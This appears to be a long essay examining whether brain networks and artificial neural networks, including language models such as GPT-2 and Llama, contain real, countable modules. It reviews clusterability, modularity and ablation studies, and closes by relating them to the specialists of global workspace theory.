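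An earlier survey of hundreds of scientists found a similar pattern. When shown unnamed maps of networks, 97% agreed on the somatomotor network, 93% on the default network and 92% on the visual network, but they agreed less on the others. The survey came from a committee that the Organization for Human Brain Mapping set up in 2020 to standardise the names of brain networks. The committee now recommends that researchers compare their results with several atlases from different laboratories. Kong and colleagues' software makes these comparisons automatically and tests whether each overlap is larger than expected by chance, but it does not impose standard names.

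The choice of atlas can change what a study appears to have found. When Kong and colleagues applied their software to brain activity during a task about other people's thoughts, the activity overlapped significantly with the "ventral attention" network of one atlas and the "language" network of another. A researcher who consulted only one atlas might describe the activity as evidence about attention or about language, depending on the atlas.

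### A common core

A realist about brain modules can accept that different methods return different lists. Maps of a coastline differ in how many bays they name, yet the coast is real, and methods that look for different things are unlikely to agree completely. If the visual, somatomotor and default networks appear across many atlases, the realist can treat them as discoveries and the other proposed networks as still to be worked out.

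This is a reasonable defence of those networks, but its strength depends on whether the atlases could have disagreed about them. Some of the 16 come from the same data or laboratory, and most divide correlations in fMRI activity. Visual regions are also close to one another, as are somatomotor regions, so wiring cost alone could make each group cluster, although their functions were well known long before community detection. The default network's recurrence is more impressive because the network joins distant parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. But it is missing from the list of fibre modules, so it has held up better when the algorithm changed than when the edges changed from activity correlations to fibres.

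The core is also too small to settle how many modules the whole brain has. Most of the disagreement is in association cortex, where the realist would have to find many of the supposed specialists for thought, memory and language. Even within the core, the number of networks varies between maps. The visual system is one network in the seven-network map of Yeo and colleagues and two in their seventeen-network map, and some atlases divide the somatomotor system into separate networks for the hand, foot and face.

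## Do the weights of trained neural networks fall into clusters?

Some of the disagreement about brain modules arises because a scan gives only a noisy estimate of each connection. In an artificial neural network, researchers know every weight exactly, and they can retrain the network with different data or different random starting weights. If the network's modules are also hard to count, measurement error cannot be the reason.

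The founding study, by Filan and colleagues, used image classifiers that have long been superseded. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called the clusters modules. The 2021 version uses only the term "clusterability" for how well a network divides into clusters, a term that leaves open whether the clusters do separate jobs.

### Absolute and relative clusterability

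Filan and colleagues divide each network into 12 groups by spectral clustering. The lower the n-cut of these groups, the higher the network's absolute clusterability.

A network can have a low n-cut just because its weights are very uneven, so that a few strong edges bind small groups of neurons together wherever those edges lie. To account for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network, and repeat this 50 times. Shuffling keeps each layer's weights but changes which neurons they connect. A network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffles.

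Their basic networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The researchers trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, and others with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. They then pruned the networks, gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero as training continued. The table gives MNIST results averaged over five networks.

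| Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 ± 0.11 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 ± 0.14 | 0 of 5 |
| Standard, then pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 ± 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, then pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |

Before training, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, and 12 equal groups of randomly chosen neurons would score about 11. Training alone therefore changed little, while pruning and dropout together had a clear effect. The L1 network looks more clusterable than the standard one if we compare only their n-cuts, but shuffling its weights would produce much better clusters, which is why the comparison with shuffled networks matters.

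### Significant but weak separation

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster, which shows how well separated the clusters are.

When divided into 10 clusters, pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 6.688, compared with 7.421 ± 0.031 for their shuffles. This means that about 67% of a cluster's edge weight leaves it on average, against 74% in the shuffled networks and 90% for ten equal groups of random neurons. The difference from the shuffles is more than 23 standard deviations, and each of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles, so it is not due to chance. But the clusters are still poorly separated. If they had equal total degrees, the average n-cut would correspond to a modularity of about 0.23, below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan gave for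 strong community structure.

Filan and colleagues repeated the test with other numbers of clusters. The next table shows the results for the same kind of network, with the n-cuts converted to percentages.

| Number of clusters | Edge weight leaving a cluster | The same in shuffles | N-cut compared with shuffles | Networks that beat all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 16% | 3% higher | 0 of 10 |
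| 4 | 46% | 51% | 10% lower | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 60% | 67% | 10% lower | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 67% | 74% | 10% lower | 10 of 10 |
| 12 | 70% | 77% | 10% lower | 5 of 5 |

The n-cut is about 10% lower than in the shuffles for every number of clusters from 4 to 12, so these results give no reason to prefer a particular number. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any number of clusters that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, had already identified not knowing the right number in advance as a main problem, and proposed a tree of clusters instead.

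The effect disappears with two clusters, probably because of the layers. Edges run only between adjacent layers, so putting the early layers in one cluster and the late layers in the other gives a low n-cut. If the average weight were the same in every layer, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.337, close to the 0.332 of the trained networks. Shuffling the weights within each layer does not change the n-cut of this division, so the shuffled networks have n-cuts just as low. The best two-way division may therefore reflect only the network's layers.

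### Pruning and learning

The sparsity left by pruning, which removes 90% of a network's edges, does not by itself explain the clusters. The shuffled networks are exactly as sparse as the originals, but they have higher n-cuts. Mathematicians have also constructed sparse graphs, called expanders, that cannot be divided into large groups without cutting many edges. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the weights that remained after pruning, keeping the pattern of connections intact. The trained networks were still more clusterable than these shuffled networks, so the strengths of the surviving weights matter as well as their positions.

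They also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles (without dropout, the n-cut was 9.34 against 9.33). With only 3,000 images and more training, the networks without dropout memorised the labels. After pruning, their n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles, and all ten networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles. So neither pruning nor the training procedure is enough to produce relative clusterability, which appeared only when the networks learned something.

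This is a good reply to the objection about pruning, but it weakens the case that the clusters are specialists. Networks that memorised random labels were about as clusterable as those that learned to read digits, even though random labels have no natural subtasks. So the clusters in the digit networks are not good evidence that those networks had divided their task into parts.

Filan and colleagues tested the link between clustering and subtasks more directly using "halves" datasets, in which each image consists of two narrow pictures side by side. In one version, the pictures belong to different classes, and the network has to give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. It could do this by processing each half separately and then combining the results. In the control version, both pictures belong to the same class, and the network only has to name that class.

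On MNIST, the gap between the pruned networks and their shuffles grew from 0.11 in the control version to 0.72 in the version with different digits, as expected if the two halves had separate clusters. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap grew only from 0.35 to 0.41, and the networks' own n-cut was slightly worse than in the control version. The researchers conclude that separable tasks raise relative but not absolute clusterability.

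Training networks on a mix of two kinds of images gave a less encouraging result. Half of the classes were digits, either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, and the other half were counts of vertical lines. If different regions of a network handled different inputs, these networks should have been more clusterable than networks trained on digits or lines alone. Without dropout, their n-cut was 8.26, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. Filan and colleagues caution that the line images are very artificial.

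### Larger image classifiers

The results for convolutional networks were less consistent. After pruning, none of the small networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was more clustered than all its shuffles. A mid-sized network called VGG, trained on small colour photographs, was reliably more clustered than all its shuffles after pruning if it had trained with dropout. Its n-cut was 6.34, against 7.98 for the shuffles. With neither dropout nor a penalty on the weights, the pruned network was less clustered than its shuffles, with an n-cut of 8.13 against 3.60.

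Filan and colleagues also analysed six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Five beat all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth beat 99. The differences were small, however:

| Network | Edge weight leaving a cluster | The same in shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

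For ResNet-50, the gap of half a percentage point is dozens of standard deviations, because its shuffled versions all have almost the same n-cut. Inception-V3 has the best-separated clusters in the table, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Shuffling preserves that architecture, so the shuffled versions have almost equally good clusters. A good absolute score can therefore reflect the network's design rather than something it learned.

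### Choices behind the score

Some networks trained with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, had an n-cut close to zero, which normally indicates excellent clusters. In these networks, the algorithm had only found a few neurons that were nearly disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained them until the n-cut was well above zero, because they thought near-zero scores did not reflect the clusterability of most of the network. This was reasonable, but it means the L2 results come from a selected sample. It also implies that, by the researchers' own standards, a low n-cut is not sufficient evidence of meaningful clusters. Clustering was less stable for the large ImageNet networks.

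A deeper problem is that many different sets of weights can make a network do exactly the same thing. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes a well-known example in networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's output for any input.

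Rescaling may change the clusters, though. Suppose a neuron receives a weight of 1 from cluster A and sends a weight of 1 to cluster B, so it could belong equally well to either. After the rescaling, its edge to A has a weight of 10 and its edge to B has a weight of 0.1, so it clearly belongs with A. Rescaling in the other direction would put it with B. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be clusterable, they normalised the weights to keep the resulting clusters meaningful. Normalising settles on one version of the weights, but the analyst has to choose the convention for doing so.

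Using neurons as nodes is also a choice. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) found that separate functions can depend on different combinations of the same neurons. No partition of individual neurons can show this separation.

### Language models

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, looked for clusters in newer models, including the small language model Pythia-70m. They divided a layer's inputs and outputs into k matched clusters and measured the share of the total squared weight that connects inputs to outputs in the same cluster. This share is 1 if no connections run between clusters, and about 1/k if the clusters are equal in size and unrelated to the weights.

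With two clusters, Pythia-70m scored 0.60, compared with 0.50 expected by chance. With four, five, six or eight clusters, its score was within about 0.01 of chance, and sometimes below it. A small image classifier also scored about 0.6 with two clusters. Golechha and colleagues conclude that ordinary training produces "highly enmeshed" clusters.

Even the score of 0.60 may not indicate any structure, because the chance level of 1/k assumes clusters of equal size. If one cluster contained 72% of the inputs and outputs and the other 28%, random weights would also score about 0.60. The comparison with 1/k could also miss a weak but significant effect, like the one in the image classifiers, that shuffling could detect. In both studies, ordinary clusters are far from separate.

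*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) found more structure in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The nodes are its 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Each head reads from and writes to a shared vector, the residual stream. Wang used the weights alone to calculate how well the directions in which one head writes match those in which a later head reads. Almost 90% of head pairs in the trained model deviated from the chance level by more than two standard deviations, compared with about 4% in a randomly initialised model. Some pairs matched unusually well and others unusually poorly.

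Wang kept only the exceptionally strong connections, which left a main network of 133 heads and 717 links, and applied the Louvain algorithm at γ = 1. The algorithm found five clusters of 19 to 38 heads, with a Q of 0.283. Each cluster spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the clusters are not just groups of heads from neighbouring layers. Nine of ten runs gave five clusters and one gave six. The first run's partition had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.84 with the others.

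The Q of 0.283 is weak evidence that these clusters are real. A random network with 133 nodes and 717 links can reach a Q of about 0.27, according to the formula of Guimerà and colleagues. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores the links' weights and the heads' uneven numbers of links, but it suggests that 0.283 is not unusual.

The evidence is better for one particular cluster. GPT-2 has five well-known induction heads, which help it to repeat a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Wang identified them by their behaviour, and all five were in the same cluster in all ten runs. If heads were assigned at random to clusters of these sizes, this would happen in about 0.2% of runs. For one type of input, the five heads also share the same strongest source, a single earlier head, which helps to explain why the algorithm groups them. The result supports the claim that these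 heads belong together, but not the claim that GPT-2 has five clusters.

Other recent studies of language models group units by what they do rather than by their weights. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) groups units whose activity is correlated and finds between 6 and 87 groups per layer at a single resolution setting. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) connects neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions, then runs the Leiden algorithm at several resolutions.

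### Training for clusters

Researchers can train a network to have separate clusters. Filan and colleagues did this by changing only the starting weights. They randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and all others by 0.6, and trained as usual. After pruning, the MNIST networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary ones, and were just as accurate. About 48% of a cluster's edge weight connected it to other clusters, compared with 74% in ordinary networks. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

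Two networks can therefore read digits equally well even when one has much clearer clusters. The difference in clustering comes from tags that the researchers assigned at random, not from the digits.

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) presents a method that imitates the pressure in brains to keep connections short. It gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections, so neurons that work together tend to end up close together. It can also swap neurons' positions to shorten their connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and adds a way to detect the resulting modules.

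Golechha and colleagues reward separation between clusters by adding their clusterability measure to the training objective. They assign neurons to clusters in advance by cutting each layer into consecutive blocks of equal size. They also tried starting from clusters that an algorithm found in the network, but the advantage did not last through training. The table shows the effect of adding the measure on Pythia-70m.

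| Number of clusters | Chance level | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Researchers can thus choose whether the same model has two almost separate clusters or eight. In language models, the separation applies only to the weight matrices trained for it, and the rest of the model still connects the clusters.

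Separating clusters can also hurt performance. Golechha and colleagues measured how far they could separate the clusters in each layer of GPT-2 small before this happened. The limit varied from layer to layer, and it was usually higher for the matrices that bring information into a layer's neurons than for those that carry information out of them. What a model has to compute may therefore limit how separate its clusters can be, even where it doesn't determine how many there are.

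## Do the groups found in neural networks do separate jobs?

Researchers knew what GPT-2's induction heads do before any algorithm put them in one cluster. For most clusters, nobody knows what the members do, and it cannot be worked out from the connections alone. Two groups of neurons with few edges between them might do different jobs, but they might also both do the same job, or each do half of every job. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections fall into separate groups. Functional modularity is the degree to which its groups perform distinct functions, and assessing it requires looking at what the groups do.

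### When separate modules specialise

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether modules do separate jobs in a network simple enough to control completely. It has two modules of 25 neurons each, with dense connections inside each module and a chosen fraction p of the possible connections between them. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to pick one of the two digits, and the right choice depends on whether one is odd and the other even. The task suits a division of labour because each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even.

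For this network, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which cannot exceed 0.5. Q is above 0.4 when p is below 1/9, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. A network in this range would count as very modular, yet the modules specialised only weakly until Q approached its maximum, when specialisation rose sharply. Q is 0.484 with ten connections in each direction and 0.498 with one, so large differences in function can accompany tiny differences in Q.

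Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, all of which showed the same trend. The first was to train a new classifier to read each digit from a single module's activity. If the classifier read the module's own digit correctly 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time, the scores after correcting for 10% chance accuracy would be 0.94 and 0.50, and the module's specialisation would be the difference, 0.44. The second was ablation, which means switching off a part to see what the network can no longer do. The third was to measure how similar a module's activity stays when one digit is fixed and the other varies.

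Specialisation depended more on scarce resources than on how separate the modules were. Modules specialised most when they had few neurons or few connections to each other. When both modules received both digits, they specialised only if a single module was too small to recognise two digits. They also specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one digit then helps to predict the other.

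The measures missed some divisions of labour. In one design, each module had its own output, and the network took its answer from the more confident module. These networks often ended up with one module making the decisions and the other supplying context. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialised, although Béna and Goodman accept that deciding is arguably a specialism too.

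Specialisation also changed from moment to moment. When only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it. When the second digit appeared, the module for that digit began to represent it instead, and specialisation then declined as the modules exchanged information. A module may therefore have no single job, even in a network of 50 neurons.

These networks are tiny, and Béna and Goodman imposed the modules instead of finding them, so the experiment cannot show how often the clusters in a large network have distinct functions. It does show that a high Q does not guarantee specialized modules. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) similarly reports that forcing a network's weights to concentrate inside modules during training reduces accuracy and does not lead the modules to develop meaningful roles in the task. Making groups of neurons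 compete for inputs worked better, producing groups whose activity correlated with the class of the input.

### Importance and coherence

The team that had introduced clusterability also made the first systematic attempt to test clusters found in trained networks. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided image classifiers into 16 clusters, or 32 for the largest ones, then split each cluster by layer. They tested the resulting groups for two properties, importance and coherence. They reasoned that if a group does a job the network needs, removing it should reduce accuracy (importance), and that if it does only one job, its neurons should respond to related features (coherence). They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

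They summarised the comparisons in two ways. A rank statistic gives extra weight to groups that beat nearly all their random counterparts, and is 0.98 on average if the clusters are no better than random. An effect measure describes the typical group, and equals 1 if that group does as well as the random groups. The table shows the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. The last column compares how unevenly the damage from removing a group falls on different classes of image.

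| Network and images | Importance, rank statistic | Importance, typical group | Unevenness across classes, typical group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

In all five networks the rank statistic is above chance, but in three of them the typical group matters less than a random one. This can happen if a partition contains a few groups that matter a great deal and many that hardly matter. Filan (2024) says in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that clustering finds important and coherent groups, "although not all groups of neurons found are so". Evidence that some groups in a partition are working parts therefore doesn't show that all of them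 are.

The results for coherence differed between features and classes. Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite each group as strongly as possible. The groups tended to respond more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs, which suggests that the neurons in a group detect related features. But the groups did not specialise in classes, since removing one usually spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing a random group did. Low importance cannot fully explain this, because it also happened in the two networks where the typical group was more important than a random one. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups perform subtasks that serve many classes. This is plausible for image recognition, but their method does not identify the subtasks.

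Clusters matched a known subtask most clearly in networks that had to add two digits shown side by side. Almost every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. The researchers had built this division into the task, as Kashtan and Alon had with their logic circuits.

Duplication among neurons is unlikely to fully explain the clusters' coherence and importance. This matters because a group of duplicates could be coherent, and perhaps important, without being an interesting part of the network. Hod and colleagues argue that clustering by activity should detect duplicates more easily than clustering by weights, yet the groups it produced were not reliably more important or coherent. They also found important groups in networks trained without dropout, a technique that encourages duplication. The tests do not show how many groups a network has, because dividing it into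 8, 12 or 16 clusters gave broadly similar results.

### Skills and topics in language models

More recent studies have looked for groups in language models, including *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025), *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire). These three differ in what they group, how they set the number of groups, and whether they intervene on the model.

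| Study | Units | What links them | What fixes the number of groups | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | Importance for the same skills | Louvain runs, merged afterwards | Further training of one group |
| Yu and colleagues | Neurons | Activity on the same inputs (no graph) | The researchers: 5, 10, 15 or 20 | None |
| Shilov and colleagues | Neurons | Influence on the same predictions | Leiden at six resolutions | Switching groups off, or everything around them |

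Bhandari and colleagues studied Llama, its chat version and Vicuna, a related model. They collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and used GPT-3.5 to label which of 53 cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, each question required. For every set, they pruned each model by removing the weights that mattered least for those questions. A weight matrix counted as important for a set if many of its weights survived and the pruning changed accuracy little. They combined these results with the skill labels to give every matrix a skill profile, and connected two matrices with a strong edge if they were important for the same skills.

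The resulting groups had significantly different skill profiles, but partly because the edges depend on those profiles. The profiles also rest on GPT-3.5's labels for the skills each question requires, which may not be the ones Llama uses to answer it. Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on and compared the result with four categories from cognitive science (memory, executive function, language and social cognition). The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, no better than chance. The model could still have specialised parts that don't match the categories psychologists use for human abilities.

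The intervention by Bhandari and colleagues is more informative. They trained the models further on questions that matched a group's skills, changing only that group, an equally large random selection of matrices, or all the matrices. Training everything gave the highest accuracy. Training the matching group changed its weights more than the alternatives did, but did not clearly improve accuracy over training the random selection.

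This is evidence against strong specialisation, but weaker than it may seem. The random selections replaced each matrix with one of the same kind from a layer or two away, which might have a similar function. The validation sets had only 100 questions, so an advantage of a few percentage points would be hard to detect. And unlike ablation, further training shows where a model can learn something new rather than which parts it is using now.

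Yu and colleagues studied three Qwen2.5 models using 8,400 prompts from seven categories, including coding, translation and ethics. They divided neurons and prompts at the same time, so each module contains some neurons and the prompts on which those neurons are most active. Their score multiplies the average activity inside modules by a term that is higher when modules are similar in size. Without this term, the search could produce one huge module and many trivial ones. Every neuron belongs to exactly one module. The method is therefore bound to return the requested number of sizeable, non-overlapping modules, whether or not the model is organised that way.

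Yu and colleagues tested whether the modules carry information by predicting a prompt's category from only the average activity of each module. With 15 modules in the largest model, a simple classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. But accuracy was still 79% with modules from k-means, which scored far worse on the researchers' own measure. The test therefore does little to show which of two partitions is better.

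A language model named the modules by summarising the prompts that activated each one most. In an example with five modules, its descriptions included short direct queries, text in languages other than English, and requests to adopt a persona. These descriptions identify kinds of prompt, and a group of neurons that responds to short queries need not have the job of answering them. As the number of modules rose from 10 to 20, narrower modules for debugging and for software and systems replaced one for algorithmic programming, and modules for creative, formal and professional writing replaced a single writing module. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions, but the same pattern would be expected from dividing any collection of related topics more finely. Ablation could help decide between these explanations, for example by showing whether removing the creative-writing neurons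 makes the model worse at writing stories but not formal letters, but the study includes no such test.

### Neurons that matter together

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups that carry out computations, without specifying the computations in advance. They ran ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, through the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they took the model's most probable next token (a word or part of one) and estimated how much each neuron contributed to that prediction. To do this, they multiplied the neuron's activity by the rate at which the prediction's log-probability changes with that activity. They kept the five most influential neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

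Shilov and colleagues connected two neurons if they were influential on the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. Each edge's weight is a z-score, which had to be at least 8. They then divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm, using the Constant Potts Model. Since no single resolution γ suited every mechanism, they used six, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the groups that had at most 128 neurons.

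They tested these candidates on about ten million new prompts with three interventions:

- **Necessity:** switching off the group must change the prediction substantially.
- **Sufficiency:** switching off the other neurons in the same layers must leave the prediction nearly unchanged. The only exceptions are a few "always on" neurons that are influential on over a fifth of all prompts.
- **Layer necessity:** switching off everything in those layers except the "always on" neurons must change the prediction substantially. Otherwise a group could pass the sufficiency test only because its layers did not matter.

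They measured change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities before and after, which is 0 if nothing changes. They counted a divergence of at least 0.7 as a substantial change and one of at most 0.2 as a nearly unchanged prediction. If the model was certain of a prediction, these thresholds correspond to the prediction's probability falling to about 50% and 82% (using natural logarithms). A group could pass in only some of its layers. The attention heads and the other layers kept working throughout, so a sufficient group can replace the other neurons in certain layers but cannot make the prediction alone.

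The best single resolution, γ = 256, yielded groups that passed all three tests in at least one layer on 5.7% of the new prompts. All six resolutions together covered 10.3%. To test how much the grouping mattered, Shilov and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Because both sets of groups contained the same neurons, most of the coverage must depend on which neurons are grouped together. The shuffled groups' 3% is still not negligible, probably in part because some neurons have large effects alone and can make any group that contains them pass the tests.

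Many of the confirmed groups do simple jobs. A language model labelled 42% of the groups at γ = 256 as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20% as suppressing or promoting particular words. It labelled only 3% as dealing with grammar, but these covered 15% of the explained prompts. A few groups do something closer to calculation, such as one with 42 neurons that supports multiplication, division and converting kilometres to miles.

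### Six neurons for "an"

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel sound. Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they chose without checking whether the group was active. Switching off the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, whereas switching off six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's most likely next word changed from "essential" to "crucial".

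Keeping only the group and four "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave a median divergence of just 0.053. This is strong evidence of a specialised part, and much more direct than any value of Q. Conversely, of 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an".

Switching off everything in these layers except the four "always on" neurons gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than switching off the six alone. The damage from an ablation therefore depends on more than how much the missing neurons contributed. Without the six, the remaining neurons may push the prediction in the wrong direction.

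The group is also highly redundant. Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of its members on 100 prompts. They switched off the other neurons in those layers, except the "always on" ones. The table gives the average divergence for some of these combinations.

| Members switched off | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
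| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting because the neurons contribute unequally to one result and can partly replace one another. Switching off neurons one at a time would not have revealed the function. Other groups work differently. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, switching off a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

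### How far interventions can choose between partitions

Interventions can rule out groups that look good in a graph but have no detectable effect, which a better score or more runs of the algorithm cannot do. They are less useful for determining exactly which neurons belong to a group. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 alone preserve the prediction almost perfectly, and removing them together with the one in layer 12 disrupts it badly. These three would therefore probably pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency as well as all six do, so the tests cannot establish whether the part that handles "an" has three members or six.

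The tests can also pass groups that are too large. Adding an irrelevant neuron to a successful group usually leaves it both necessary and sufficient, and in the extreme case a group of all the neurons in an important layer would pass. The limit of 128 neurons prevents this, but Shilov and colleagues call that limit arbitrary. With a limit of 16, coverage falls to 6.7%. A stricter test could require every member to make a difference, but it would reject the "an" group, which still works when any one member is removed.

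Testing individual groups, even perfectly, does not test the partition as a whole. The interventions confirm only some of a partition's groups, and only on some prompts, leaving about nine in ten prompts unexplained. Shilov and colleagues stress that this does not rule out small mechanisms behind the remaining behaviour. Their method covers only the last position in a prompt, and its results are sensitive to the resolution and to the data used to build the graph. It also detects frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones. At each resolution it puts each neuron in only one group, which can separate neurons that work together or hide a neuron's second job.

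None of the six partitions is sufficient on its own. Groups from the best single resolution, γ = 256, account for little more than half of the pooled coverage, and the best pair of resolutions, 128 and 512, does not include it. This counts against the realist hope that one level of detail contains all the real parts.

It does not refute realism about the parts themselves. The "an" neurons affect what Llama writes whether or not anyone is studying grammar, and the algorithm found them without being told to look for articles. The lack of a single best γ should not surprise a realist either, given Lancichinetti and Fortunato's results on modules of very unequal size. A realist can still hold that the confirmed groups are real while giving up the idea that they form a partition.

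Pluralists can agree with much of this, but they would need more evidence to show that the right groups depend on the question. Coverage could rise with more resolutions just because more candidate groups are tested, or because neurons have several jobs and different partitions reveal different ones. Comparing the members of the confirmed groups across resolutions would help to distinguish these explanations. If small groups sit inside larger ones, and each has its own effect, that would support the realist's view that the parts form a tree. If the groups only partly overlap, they can't all fit in one tree, and which groups to report would depend on the behaviour one wants to explain.

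## Can modules be counted as specialists?

The six "an" neurons in Llama are a good candidate for a specialist, a part that performs a distinct function. Global workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness, holds that a conscious system has many specialists, which work unconsciously and in parallel. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) compares them to the audience in a dark theatre. Information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for the stage, the global workspace, where all the specialists can use it. Some people think this explains how information becomes widely available but not why it feels like anything to have it.

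Anyone who cites a partition as evidence that a brain or a language model meets this requirement is assuming that its modules are specialists.

### What the theory requires

In *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Baars (1988) calls the specialists processors. He defines a processor as an organised set of processes "that work together in the service of a particular function". The definition has no criterion for connection density.

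Much of Baars's evidence for separate processors comes from behaviour. Someone meaning to open a tin of cat food opened a tin of rice pudding and offered it to the cat. In slips like this, whole components of an action change places while the rest runs smoothly, which suggests that the components are separate. In other studies, people heard "They all rose" and then decided whether "flower" or "stood" was a real word. For the first few hundred milliseconds, the sentence gave "stood" no advantage, so looking up a word's meanings seems to be independent of working out the grammar.

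Such tests can show that two processors are separate, but they do not give a fixed count. Baars thinks processors can contain other processors. The language processor includes one for syntax, which may include one for noun phrases, which may include one just for the word "the". Processors can also be "decomposed and recomposed with great flexibility" to suit the task, and with practice several components often begin to behave as one. The number of specialists could therefore change as a person learns to read or type.

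*A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) proposed how neurons could implement global workspace theory. Its processors occupy "topologically distinct cortical domains" and fall into "five major categories": perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. A category can contain more than one processor. For example, the visual areas V1 and V4 are separate processors that both belong to perception.

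Their computer model also shows one way to tell two processors apart. It performs the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. One network handles colours and another words. The workspace learns to strengthen the first while suppressing the second, which would be impossible if they were a single processor that could only be strengthened or suppressed as a whole.

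In *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, Zacks and Jablonka (2023) note that the 1998 paper does not explain why there are five categories, or whether they are meant to be complete and free of overlap. They compare these five with the four in unlimited associative learning, a theory of minimal consciousness. In that theory, attention arises from networks exciting and inhibiting one another, so it needs no specialists of its own. This disagreement is about what the neurons do, so knowing every edge in the brain would not settle it.

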